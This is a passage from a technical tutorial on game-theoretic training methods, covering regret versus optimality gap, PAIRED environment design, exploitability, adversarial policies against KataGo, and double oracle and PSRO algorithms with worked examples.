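The generator searches for the wrong maps if its payoff is wrong. Suppose a solver player can choose between solvers A and B, and the generator can choose between compact and spread-out maps.

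| | Compact maps (shortest trip 10 km) | Spread-out maps (shortest trip 100 km) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 km, gap 50% | 101 km, gap 1% |
| B | 10.5 km, gap 5% | 104 km, gap 4% |

If the payoff is the length of the trip, the generator always chooses spread-out maps, because even a perfect trip on one is longer than any trip on a compact map. The solver player then chooses A, which saves 3 km, despite A's 50 per cent optimality gap on compact maps. If the payoff is the optimality gap, the solver player chooses B, whose gap is at most 5 per cent on any map.

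The length of a trip is the shortest possible length plus an excess. The solver can influence only the excess, so a generator that maximises total length may pick maps on which every trip is long. Regret is the excess, or more generally the difference between the best achievable result and the actual one. The optimality gap is regret divided by the shortest length.

Regret and the gap can lead to different choices of solver. On the two kinds of map, A's regrets are 5 km and 1 km, and B's are 0.5 km and 4 km. The best mixture for regret plays A about 47 per cent of the time and has an average regret of 2.6 km on each kind of map. The best choice for the gap is B alone. A company that pays for fuel may care about regret in kilometres, whereas a researcher comparing maps of different sizes will usually want the gap.

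This problem arises in the game that Wang and colleagues defined, because their generator also chooses the number of cities. On their test maps, the shortest trips average 3.43 units for 20 cities, 4.99 for 50 and 6.20 for 100. A solver whose trips through 20 cities were 50 per cent longer than the shortest possible would still produce shorter trips than a perfect solver on 100 cities, so a generator whose payoff was raw length would keep choosing 100.

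Their payoff is the gap, which avoids this. But they report that their program skips the optimal solver in two of its training updates, arguing that the goals stay approximately the same. This is plausible for the update to the solver being trained, because a map's shortest length does not depend on that solver, and leaving the length out only gives more weight to maps with long trips. The other update changes how often the generator picks each number of cities. If raw length replaces the gap there, the update will favour large maps even when the solver handles them well.

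### Regret in the design of training environments

An extreme form of the same problem occurs in unsupervised environment design, where an agent trains in worlds that another program builds for it. An adversary whose only objective is to lower the agent's score can build a maze with no route to the goal. Google Research's *PAIRED* gives an example of such a maze and notes that the agent can learn nothing from it.

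*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced PAIRED, which uses regret instead. It trains a second agent, the antagonist, in the same mazes as the first, the protagonist. The builder's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1. Both agents score 1 in an easy maze and 0 in an impossible one, so the builder gets 0 for either. It gets 1 when only the antagonist solves the maze. It therefore learns to build mazes that are hard but possible. As the protagonist learns to solve them, the builder has to make more complex ones.

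The builder and the antagonist share a payoff, and the protagonist receives the negative of that payoff, so the game is zero-sum between two teams. At an equilibrium, the builder produces the mazes on which the protagonist falls furthest short of the best possible policy. In the paper's experiments, agents trained with PAIRED did better in difficult new environments than agents trained in random environments or against a builder that only minimised their payoff.

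A weak antagonist makes regret look smaller than it is, because the antagonist's score is below the best possible one. The same happens in route planning when researchers measure the gap against a heuristic that does not always find the shortest route.

Worst-case regret is an incomplete measure of generalisation. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) describes a problem called regret stagnation. Some environments have a high regret that no policy can remove, for example because the agent cannot observe the information it needs. Once the builder chooses only these environments, the agent stops practising in others where it could still improve. Two policies can both have a worst-case regret of 5, even if one has a regret of 5 in every other environment and the other has a regret of 1. Their exploitability is the same, although almost any user would prefer the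 second policy.

### Low exploitability and a poor average

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both meanings of generalisation in repeated rock-paper-scissors. A match lasts 1,000 throws, so a player can look for patterns in the opponent's play. The test opponents are 43 hand-written programs, mostly entries from two international competitions. They range from one that always plays rock to the competition winners, which switch between many ways of predicting the next throw.

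Hennes and colleagues report an agent's average return against these programs, its largest average loss to any one of them, and the average return minus that loss. In their own method, a language model writes policies as code. The figures for the first three agents come from an earlier study.

| Agent | Average return | Largest loss | Return minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.5 | 8.6 | −9.1 |
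| Contextual regret minimisation | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
| Language model that predicts each throw | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Code policies, best combined score | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| Code policies written without information about opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 | −478.9 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |

The Q-learning agent, which learns by trial and error how good each throw is given the last ten rounds, has the smallest worst loss in the table. But it wins almost nothing on average, and its combined score is lower than that of a program that plays at random. Random play is the extreme case, with zero exploitability and no gain even against an opponent who always plays rock. Code policies written without information about opponents do well on average but lose very badly to one opponent.

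The Q-learning agent's true exploitability may be much higher than 8.6, because that figure covers only 43 opponents. If the agent's throws follow a fixed rule, an opponent who knew the rule could win all 1,000 throws. A small loss to a list of test programs is weaker evidence of generalisation than low exploitability in the full game. PSRO does not guarantee that even the loss to the test programs will be small, as the last row shows.

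In route planning, an easy kind of map corresponds to a weak opponent. A solver trained only for its worst case gains nothing by improving on easy maps, even if its users bring those most often.

### Superhuman Go programs and trained adversaries

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, is the opposite case. It gets excellent results against ordinary opponents, but its worst case is very poor. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked it with an adversary trained only on games against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not read its weights. It started from random play and faced stronger versions of KataGo as it improved, first from later stages of training and then with more search before each move.

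Their first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then blocked this tactic with a hand-written rule and trained a new adversary, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. The new adversary won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo without search. It won 95.7 per cent when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans. KataGo without the rule lost 72 per cent of its games even when it examined 10 million positions per move.

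These adversaries beat KataGo but lose to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats, so the three form a cycle as in rock-paper-scissors. An equilibrium strategy wins at least half its games on average over both colours, so an adversary's 95.7 per cent win rate against KataGo means that KataGo's exploitability is at least 45.7 percentage points, out of a possible 50. KataGo's results against strong players had not revealed this weakness.

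In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. For the first, KataGo's developer had already added positions from the ring attack to a small share of its training games. For the second, the researchers trained a defender and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they built a program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer. They then trained new adversaries against each defence.

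| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move by the defender | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special training positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Special training positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Special training positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
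| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. Most of the other attacks are variants of the ring that differ in ways a human player would find unimportant.

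The nine-round experiment shows how exploitability in a restricted game can differ from exploitability in the full game. With enough search, the final defender lost only a few per cent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing budget, won 81 per cent of its games when the defender searched 512 positions per move. The defence had some effect, since that adversary's win rate fell to 4 per cent when the defender searched 4,096 positions. But the last adversary in the series won 42 per cent even at 65,536 positions.

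Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a fixed attack takes much less computing than finding new attacks. In the nine-round experiment, attacks took 18 times as much computing as defences. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a program robust, and that PSRO is one method that might find and remove a program's weaknesses automatically. The vision transformer's losses show that KataGo's type of network is not the only cause of these weaknesses, and self-play training remains a likely cause.

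Events in 2026 suggest that the ordinary and worst-case strength of Go programs still differ. 강 (2026) reported in a Korean newspaper article, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, that Shin Jin-seo, the highest-ranked human player, beat KataGo two games to one in July. But he played with a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to a Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). In August a user's column on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), quoted the former world champion Ke Jie as claiming that deliberately senseless play beats the best programs even when the program has a nine-stone head start. The column cites no game records, so it is weak evidence for the size of the effect. However, Tseng and colleagues had already found that a human expert could carry out several of their attacks.

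### Why the measure fails outside two-player zero-sum games

These results all assume that one player's loss is the opponent's gain. Without that condition, zero exploitability guarantees very little. Suppose two drivers each earn 1 if they keep to the same side of the road and 0 otherwise. If both keep left, neither can gain by switching sides, so their NashConv is zero. But a driver who always keeps left earns 0 against someone who always keeps right.

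The repeated prisoner's dilemma that Chong and colleagues studied is not zero-sum either. In its two-choice version, each player earns 4 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. Two players who always defect are at an equilibrium with zero exploitability, but each earns 1 per round instead of the 4 they would earn if both cooperated. A player who always defects also never scores less than its opponent in a match. Chong and colleagues therefore had to define generalisation twice, once by matches won and once by average payoff.

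A hostile opponent is a poor test when players share a goal. In the cooking game Overcooked, two players receive the same reward, and a partner trying to lower it can block the tested agent's way. No agent can do well with such a partner, so failing with one doesn't reveal a mistake. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) excludes sabotage by requiring the adversary's policy to be optimal for some possible partner. Even with this restriction, the search for adversaries found a partner with which a fixed policy earned 4.6, compared with 240 when it played with a copy of itself.

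In a game with three players, an equilibrium policy can lose to opponents who change together, even if all payoffs add up to zero. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and the odd one out pays 1 to each of the others. If all three choose at random, each earns 0 on average and nobody can gain by changing alone, so exploitability is zero. But if two of them agree always to choose heads, the third, still choosing at random, is the odd one out half the time and loses 1 on average.

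## Policy-space response oracles step by step

Double oracle and PSRO replace a game that is too large to solve with a smaller one that grows. In each round, they solve the game between the policies found so far, search all possible policies for one that beats the solution, and add it. Double oracle computes best responses and payoffs exactly, while PSRO learns best responses and estimates payoffs from sample games. This lets PSRO work with neural networks, but its guarantees are weaker.

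### Double oracle

McMahan and colleagues designed double oracle for games that have too many policies to list but in which the best response to a known opponent is easy to compute. In their example, a robot's policies are routes across a building, and its adversary's policies are camera positions. If the robot knows how likely each camera position is, it can calculate the average penalty for crossing each square of the map. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, then finds the route with the lowest total penalty. To find the adversary's best response, the program tries every camera position against the robot's mixture of routes.

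Applied to the game between solver and generator, the method starts with one arbitrary policy for each player and repeats four steps:

1. Solve the restricted game, which gives a solver mixture p and a generator mixture q.
2. Find the solver with the smallest gap against q, and call that gap L.
3. Find the generator with the largest gap against p, and call that gap U.
4. Stop if U − L is below a chosen tolerance. Otherwise add both best responses to the populations.

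The value of the game lies between L and U, and U − L is the NashConv of the pair. The program can therefore compute in every round how far, at most, its solver mixture is from the best possible one.

On a map of 135 by 113 squares with 92 possible camera positions, double oracle needed 30 rounds and 18.3 seconds. Solving the whole game as a single linear program took 8,713 seconds, partly because the computer ran short of memory. On the smallest problem, double oracle took 1.9 seconds and the linear program took 56.8. McMahan and colleagues tried seven problems. The one with the most camera positions, 328, took the most rounds, 47, so the adversary's population never held more than 48 positions.

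### What PSRO changes

Nobody has an equivalent of Dijkstra's algorithm for finding the best poker player or the best neural route planner. Lanctot and colleagues kept the loop but, as Bighashdel and colleagues explain, generalised it in three ways. The oracle may return an approximate best response, the payoffs may be estimates from simulation, and the players may train against mixtures other than the restricted equilibrium. The resulting procedure is:

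1. Give each player a population of one policy. Lanctot and colleagues start with a policy that chooses its moves uniformly at random.
2. Fill in the missing entries of the payoff table. Each pair of policies plays many games, and the average result becomes the entry.
3. Compute a meta-strategy for each player from the table.
4. Train a new policy for each player by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error to increase its reward. Before each training game, draw the opponent from the other player's meta-strategy.
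5. Add the new policies to the populations and return to step 2. Stop after a set number of rounds, or when the estimated exploitability falls below a threshold.

In step 2, each solver in a solver–generator game plans routes on a sample of maps from each generator. In step 4, the opponents do not learn, so each player faces an ordinary single-player learning problem. The learner is not told which opponent it has drawn, so it trains for the best average result. In a long game, however, it may be able to recognise the opponent from its moves.

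Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*, call the three phases of a round "complete", "solve" and "expand". Completing the table takes more work as the populations grow, because when each player has k policies, adding one more for each creates 2k + 1 new entries. Lanctot and colleagues ran PSRO for up to 20 rounds in Leduc poker, which would produce 21 policies per player and 441 entries. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, played 3,000 games per entry, also in Leduc poker. At that rate, 441 entries would require about 1.3 million games, in addition to those used for training.

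Training also takes a lot of computation, because a new network may have to relearn basic skills that earlier ones already had. Lanctot and colleagues therefore built a parallel version, deep cognitive hierarchies. It fixes the number of policies in advance and trains them all at once, each in its own process against a mixture of policies from lower levels. Each process estimates its mixture during training, which removes the need for a payoff table. But each process uses slightly outdated copies of the other policies, so this version only approximates PSRO.

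### Older methods as special cases

Lanctot and colleagues showed that several older methods follow the same loop and differ only in the meta-strategy that sets the opponents for the next round.

| Opponents for the new policy | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| The newest finished policy | Iterated best response |
| The opponent's policy that is still in training | Independent reinforcement learning |
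| All finished policies, equally often | Fictitious play |
| The equilibrium mixture of the restricted game | Double oracle |

Iterated best response is the procedure that cycled between S1 and S2 in the three-by-three example. In independent reinforcement learning, both players learn at the same time, each against the other's current policy. If the game is symmetric and both players use the same network, this is self-play. Fictitious play counts a policy twice if it was the best response in two rounds. Other meta-strategies give every policy in the population at least a small probability.

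The choice affects both the policies that a run finds and the quality of the final mixture. Starting from S1 and G1, fictitious play finds G2, S3, G3 and S2, in that order. It reaches S3 in its second round, whereas iterated best response never finds it. But after four rounds its average solver mixture is 40 per cent S1, 20 per cent S2 and 40 per cent S3, which has a gap of 7.6 per cent on G3. Further rounds bring the average towards the equilibrium, but may do so slowly. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) describes the speed of fictitious play as one of the oldest open problems in game theory.

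### The example, round by round

Double oracle solves the same example exactly after four additions. All values in the table below are gaps in per cent. L is the smallest gap that any solver has against the generator's current mixture, and U is the solver mixture's worst-case gap in the full game.

| Round | Solvers | Generators | Solver's mixture | Restricted value | L | U | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
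| 1 | S1 | G1 | S1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | G2 |
| 2 | S1 | G1, G2 | S1 | 9 | 3 | 9 | S2 |
| 3 | S1, S2 | G1, G2 | 1/3 S1, 2/3 S2 | 5 | 4 | 5 | S3 |
| 4 | S1, S2, S3 | G1, G2 | S3 | 4 | 4 | 12 | G3 |
| 5 | S1, S2, S3 | G1, G2, G3 | 8/29 S1, 16/29 S2, 5/29 S3 | 4.83 | 4.83 | 4.83 | None |

In round 1, S1 is already the best response to G1, so only the generator gains a policy. In round 2, the generator switches to G2, and S2 has the smallest gap against it. In round 3, the solver's mixture has a gap of 5 per cent against both G1 and G2 and 3.33 per cent against G3, so the generator cannot improve. The generator plays G1 and G2 equally often, and S3 has a gap of 4 per cent against that mixture, compared with 5 per cent for both S1 and S2.

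In round 4, S3 replaces the mixture because its gap is 4 per cent on both known generators. Its gap on G3, which is not yet in the table, is 12 per cent, so the solver's worst case rises from 5 to 12 per cent before it falls to 4.83. The restricted value of 4 per cent is too low, because no solver mixture can guarantee it in the full game. In round 2, the restricted value was 9 per cent, well above the true value, because the solver's population was too small.

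The stopping rule affects the result. According to *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026), double oracle programs commonly stop when the restricted value changes by less than a threshold between rounds. With a threshold of 1.5 percentage points, this rule would stop the example in round 4, because the restricted value has moved only from 5 to 4, and would return S3 alone, with a worst case of 12 per cent. A rule that stops when U − L is below 1.5 would stop in round 3, with a worst case of 5 per cent.

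With exact best responses, a program can also save the mixture with the lowest U so far. If it ran out of time in round 4, it would still have the round-3 mixture. A separate calculation can find the least exploitable mixture over the whole population.

The worst case can rise during a run in other games too. McAleer and colleagues constructed a three-by-three game in which exploitability, defined as the sum over the players, rises from 2 to 4 after the first additions. They then extended it to a family of games in which exploitability increases in every round except the last. When they trained neural networks to play a game with continuous moves, PSRO's exploitability rose many times and took about 5 million training episodes to return to the level of its random starting policies.

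### Why the exact method finishes

If both players have finitely many policies, double oracle always reaches an equilibrium. The proof has two parts. Let (p, q) be the equilibrium of the restricted game in some round, and let r be the value of that game.

First, suppose that neither player can improve on r by switching to any other policy in the full game. Then p and q are an equilibrium of the full game, and r is its value.

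Now suppose a player can improve on r. The best response cannot already be in that player's population, because p and q are an equilibrium of the restricted game, so no policy in the populations does better than r. The round therefore adds at least one new policy. Since there are finitely many policies, this can happen only finitely many times.

The argument also limits the number of rounds. Wang, Liu and colleagues give the bound

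number of expansions ≤ (all solvers − starting solvers) + (all generators − starting generators)

In the example, this is (3 − 1) + (3 − 1) = 4, and the run uses all four. Rock-paper-scissors also requires every policy because its only equilibrium mixes all three.

The proof needs an equilibrium meta-strategy. Muller and colleagues give an example in which a different one fails. Their game has five policies, A, B, C, D and X, and X beats each of the others by a small margin. They used α-Rank, a meta-strategy that follows a random walk from policies to others that beat them and weights each policy by how often the walk visits it. Starting from C, the run adds D, A and B. The best response to the next mixture is then C, which is already in the population, so the run stops without adding X. Under double oracle's rule, C's large advantage over the mixture would have shown that the mixture was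 not an equilibrium.

### What breaks when best responses are learned

A learned oracle undermines the first part of the proof, because training can miss an improvement that exists. Suppose the generator's training misses G3 in round 4 of the example and returns G1 or G2. Both have a gap of 4 per cent against S3, and no solver does better than 4 per cent against the generator's mixture. The program would calculate U − L = 0 and stop, although the true worst case is 12 per cent and the true NashConv is 8 points.

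The second part of the proof also becomes less useful. A network on a real computer has finitely many possible settings, but far too many for the limit on rounds to matter. Training can keep returning networks that differ slightly from earlier ones and play no better, so a growing population is not evidence of progress.

Bighashdel and colleagues state a weaker guarantee, that in finite games PSRO with an equilibrium meta-strategy converges given enough rounds, as long as the oracle has a non-zero chance of finding an improvement whenever one exists. For example, if each independent training run has at least a 10 per cent chance of finding an existing improvement, the chance that 29 runs in a row miss it is below 5 per cent. But researchers rarely know how likely a neural network oracle is to find an improvement, and the chance may be lowest for the rarest weaknesses.

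Bighashdel and colleagues report that when a search finds no improvement with the computing power available, the result is more modestly called a "resource-bounded" Nash equilibrium.

Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki point out that programs in the PSRO family also rarely solve the restricted game exactly, and usually run an iterative method for a limited time. The resulting error is easier to check, because the program can compare every policy in the table with the current mixture.

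### Errors in the payoff table

Wellman and colleagues list several ways in which a game estimated by simulation can differ from the real one. For example, the simulator may be inaccurate, the estimated game usually includes only some of the policies, and its payoffs contain sampling errors. The effect of payoff errors has a simple bound.

Suppose every estimated payoff is within ε of its true value, and let p and q be an equilibrium of the estimated game. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) proves that neither player can then gain more than 2ε in the true restricted game by switching to another policy. Switching cannot raise a player's estimated payoff. The true payoff is at most ε higher than estimated after switching and at most ε lower than estimated before, so the true gain is at most 2ε.

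Adding the two players' gains suggests a NashConv of up to 4ε, but in a zero-sum game the limit is half that. The pair's NashConv is zero in the estimated game, and, as with the changing payoffs in the inspection game, errors of up to ε can alter it by at most 2ε. In the full game, the bound becomes

NashConv ≤ 2ε + solver's undiscovered gain + generator's undiscovered gain

More simulation reduces only the first term.

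In round 3 of the example, the true gaps of S1 are 1 and 9 per cent against G1 and G2, and those of S2 are 7 and 3. Suppose the estimates are 1.5 and 8.5 for S1 and 7.5 and 2.5 for S2, so every error is half a point. The estimated equilibrium has probability 5/12 on S1 and 7/12 on S2. It appears to guarantee a gap of at most 5 per cent, but its true gap on G2 is (5·9 + 7·3)/12 = 5.5 per cent. The restricted NashConv is half a point, within the bound of one point.

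The number of samples needed follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that an average of independent samples is far from the true average. To cover the whole table, one can add up the probabilities of a large error in each entry, as in *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games* (2023). If payoffs lie in a range of width R, the table has K entries, and the acceptable probability of any error above ε is δ, then

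samples per entry = R²·ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²)

is enough. For ten solvers and ten generators, gaps between 0 and 20 per cent and an error of at most half a point with 95 per cent probability, this gives about 6,600 maps per entry. Halving the error requires four times as many maps. A table with 100 times as many entries needs only about 56 per cent more maps per entry, because K appears inside the logarithm. But the range R has to include the rarest and worst maps, and if some gaps are as high as 100 per cent, the requirement is 25 times larger.

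Published experiments have used far fewer samples. Tuyls and colleagues analysed results from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, using between 63 and 133 games for each pair of versions. They concluded, with a probability of at least 78 per cent, that one of three versions was an equilibrium strategy to within 2ε, where ε = 0.15. The payoffs are win rates, so another version might still have won up to 30 percentage points more often.

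Tuyls and colleagues analysed PSRO in Leduc poker, estimating each of nine entries from 100 games with payoffs between −13 and 13 chips. This version of the game penalised illegal moves and was no longer zero-sum, so each entry contained two payoffs. For all 18 payoffs, the formula guarantees only that every estimate is within about 4.7 chips of its true value with 95 per cent probability. The actual errors were probably much smaller, because Hoeffding's inequality holds even when payoffs are spread as widely as possible. Still, the guarantee is too weak to rank policies that differ by one or two chips.

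### Games that take exponentially many rounds

The limit on double oracle's rounds depends on the number of policies, which can be enormous even in a game with short rules. For example, a player who makes k yes-or-no choices without seeing anything has 2^k policies. Zhang and Sandholm constructed games in which double oracle does not finish in far fewer rounds than this limit.

The main example is a zero-sum game in which both players choose a whole number from 0 to n − 1 at the same time. Equal numbers give a draw. The player with the larger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if the numbers differ by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose n − 1.

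Suppose both populations start with 0. The best response to 0 is 1, which wins 2 points, whereas any larger number wins only 1. Once both populations contain 0 and 1, the restricted equilibrium is for both players to choose 1, and the best response to that is 2. Each round adds only the next number, so the method needs n − 1 rounds to reach the equilibrium.

To make the rules short, Zhang and Sandholm set n = 2^k and have the players choose their numbers one binary digit at a time, without seeing each other's digits. The game's state has to record only how the two numbers compare so far, so the number of states grows in proportion to k. With k = 20, each player has about a million policies. Even with random starting numbers, there is a one in four chance that both lie in the lower half, in which case the method needs more than 500,000 rounds.

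Every restricted equilibrium and best response in this game is unique, so the result does not depend on how the program breaks ties. In some of Zhang and Sandholm's other games, it does depend on this. If the larger number always wins 1 point, for example, every larger number is a best response to the current one. A program that picks the smallest of them moves up one step at a time, while a program that picks the largest reaches the equilibrium almost immediately. Zhang and Sandholm assume "adversarial" tie-breaking in such cases, meaning the program always makes the choice that prolongs the run.

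Their results for zero-sum games are:

| Game | What the players see | Starting policies | Tie-breaking | Rounds | Exploitability during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One player guesses the other's k-digit string | Everything | Any | Any | About 2^k for an exact equilibrium | Falls steadily |
| Larger number wins, with a bonus for winning by one | Nothing | Random | No ties arise | About 2^k | Stays high |
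| Larger number wins | Everything | Random | Adversarial best responses | About 2^k | Stays high |
| One of k small games, chosen at random | Everything | Adversarial | Adversarial best responses and equilibria | At least 2^(k−1) | Stays near 2/k |

In the last game, each position can arise from only one sequence of moves, as in the game trees of poker. The slow run relies on adding best responses that do not improve a player's payoff. A program that requires a minimum improvement before it adds a policy would avoid this example, but not the other three.

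Stopping early still gives a useful result in the string-guessing game, because 2t rounds are enough to reach a pair of mixtures from which neither player can gain more than 1/t. In the game with the bonus, the current mixture can be as exploitable as the starting policy even after half a million rounds. If both players start at 0, then in every round until the last, each can gain 2 points by switching, so NashConv stays at 4, its maximum, and then drops to zero. A stopping rule based on changes in the restricted value would end the run almost at once, because that value is zero in every round.

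These are worst cases, and Zhang and Sandholm note that double oracle typically needs only tens or hundreds of rounds to reach strong play, even in games far too large to enumerate. They leave open whether it can take exponentially long in zero-sum games with poker-like trees when ties are not broken adversarially. Still, a flat exploitability curve cannot show whether a run is close to the end, and needing few rounds in one game does not guarantee the same in another.

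Progress is slow in the game with the bonus because the method always adds the most profitable response. A less profitable response can be a better addition to the population. For example, if the oracle returned n − 1 in the first round, that response would win 1 point instead of 2, but the method would reach the equilibrium in the next round.

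## How mixing a population lowers the worst-case loss

A larger population makes play safer only if the method also mixes its policies well. In round 4 of the worked run, the solver's population already contained S1, S2 and S3, but the restricted equilibrium played only S3, whose gap can reach 12 per cent. Mixing all three in the ratio 8:16:5 limits the gap to at most 4.83 per cent.

The mixture does better because its gap against any generator is an average over its members, and the members fail against different generators. If L(i, j) is the gap of solver i against generator j, and p_i is the probability of solver i, then

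max over j of [sum over i of p_i·L(i, j)] ≤ sum over i of p_i·[max over j of L(i, j)]

The right side is the average of the members' worst cases. The two sides are equal only if a single generator is the worst one for every solver in the mixture. In the example, the solvers' worst cases of 9, 7 and 12 per cent average 8.41 per cent with the weights 8:16:5, but each comes from a different generator, so no single generator causes all three losses.

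This inequality does not guarantee that a mixture beats its best member, which requires the other members to do better where the best member is weakest. S2 has the lowest worst case, a gap of 7 per cent on G1, where S1 has a gap of only 1 per cent. Moving probability from S2 to S1 lowers the gap on G1 and raises it on G2, until both reach 5 per cent when S1 has a probability of one third. The gap on G3 is then 3.33 per cent, so it can rise somewhat without becoming the worst case. S3 has a gap of 4 per cent on both G1 and G2, so adding it lowers both gaps while raising the gap on G3. All three gaps equal 4.83 per cent when S3 has a probability of 5/29.

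Mixing does not help when the members share a weakness. Suppose the generator could also produce maps on which all three solvers have a gap of 7 per cent. Every mixture would then have a worst case of at least 7 per cent, which S2 achieves alone. Mixing also does not help if one member does at least as well as the mixture against every opponent, as the highest-rated policy does in a transitive game.

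A useful mixture may need only a few members of the population. *Online Double Oracle* (Dinh, Yang and colleagues, 2021) proves that if one player has far more policies than the other and the equilibrium is unique, both players' equilibrium mixtures contain the same number of policies. With three generators, a unique equilibrium therefore uses at most three solvers, even if thousands are available.

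### Population exploitability

A population's quality depends on the best mixture it allows, whichever mixture a method happens to play. Population exploitability measures this, since it is the full-game exploitability of that best mixture. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, average it over the two players:

population exploitability = ½·[min over p of max over q′ of V(p, q′) − max over q of min over p′ of V(p′, q)]

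Here p and q are mixtures over the two populations, while p′ and q′ may be any policies in the full game. The two terms can be optimised separately, so each player's best mixture can be found without knowing the other's population.

In round 4, the solver's population can limit the gap to 4.83 per cent, and the generator's population, G1 and G2, can guarantee a gap of at least 4 per cent. Population exploitability is therefore (4.83 − 4)/2, or about 0.41 points. The restricted equilibrium's exploitability is almost ten times as high, at (12 − 4)/2, or 4 points.

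Population exploitability cannot rise when a population grows, because every mixture of the old policies is still available. It is zero if and only if the populations contain all the policies used in some equilibrium of the full game.

The difference between a population and the mixture over it also appears in larger games. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki tested Online Double Oracle, a method explained below, on a four-card version of Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for prizes. The restricted equilibrium of its final populations had an exploitability of 0.366 on their scale, while the average mixture the method had played over the same policies scored 0.172. Population exploitability was therefore at most 0.172, and judging the populations by their restricted equilibrium would have at least doubled their apparent exploitability.

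### Anytime PSRO

McAleer and colleagues designed a method that looks directly for the least exploitable mixture. The exact version, anytime double oracle, solves two games in each round instead of one. In the solver's game, the solver may use only the policies in its population, but the generator may use any policy. The generator's game reverses this restriction. Each player then adds to its population a best response to the other's mixture.

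When the population contains S1, S2 and S3, the solution to the solver's game is the 8:16:5 mixture, even if the generator's population does not yet contain G3. In McAleer and colleagues' three-by-three game, double oracle raises exploitability from 2 to 4 after the first additions, whereas the anytime version reduces it to 4/3.

The worst case cannot rise from one round to the next, for the same reason that population exploitability cannot. McAleer and colleagues also prove that the method reaches an equilibrium in at most as many rounds as there are policies. But its worst case is not always lower than double oracle's, as the running example shows. Both methods start with S1 and G1. In rounds 2 and 3, several mixtures are equally good, and the anytime version plays G1 and G2 equally often.

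| Round | Double oracle: solver's worst case | Double oracle: NashConv | Anytime: solvers | Anytime: solver's worst case | Anytime: NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | S1 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | S1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | S1, S3 | 7.64 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | S1, S3 | 7.64 | 2.81 |
| 5 | 4.83 | 0 | S1, S2, S3 | 4.83 | 0 |

The anytime version avoids the jump to 12 per cent, but a user who stopped in round 3 would have been better off with double oracle, which had found S2 by then.

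Round 4 also shows why the guarantee requires new best responses. The generator is already playing its equilibrium mixture, and S1, S2 and S3 all have a gap of 4.83 per cent against it. A program that broke this tie by picking S1 or S3 would add nothing and stop with a worst case of 7.64 per cent. McAleer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and note that new best responses may be hard to find in the learned version.

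In a large game, nobody can solve even the half-restricted game exactly. The learned version, Anytime PSRO, therefore trains the opponent and the mixture together:

1. Give every policy in the solver's population the same probability.
2. Train a generator network for a short time against the current mixture.
3. Move probability towards the solvers that do well against that network, and return to step 2.
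4. After a set number of repetitions, add the network to the generator's population.

The same procedure runs with the roles reversed. If the solver's mixture gives S3 too much probability, the generator can learn to produce G3, and S3 then loses probability. In the neural network experiments, the program updated the probabilities every ten training steps and estimated each member's payoff from its latest 1,000 games.

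If the best responses are exact and the mixture in each half-restricted game is within ε of the best, exploitability can rise by at most 2ε from one round to the next. The learned version has no such guarantee, because its single opponent may be far from a best response. If the generator network never finds G3, the probabilities will move back to S3.

In experiments, Anytime PSRO did better than PSRO in 13-card Goofspiel and in a game with continuous moves, where its exploitability rarely increased. In Leduc poker with neural networks, the two performed about equally well, although Anytime PSRO had a smoother exploitability curve. With a simpler learner that stores a table of values, Anytime PSRO beat PSRO in Leduc, but both ended with far higher exploitability than specialised poker algorithms achieve. *Self-Play PSRO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adds that a method that never increases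 exploitability may fail to decrease it, because the policy it adds may not help the mixture.

### Mixtures built by online learning

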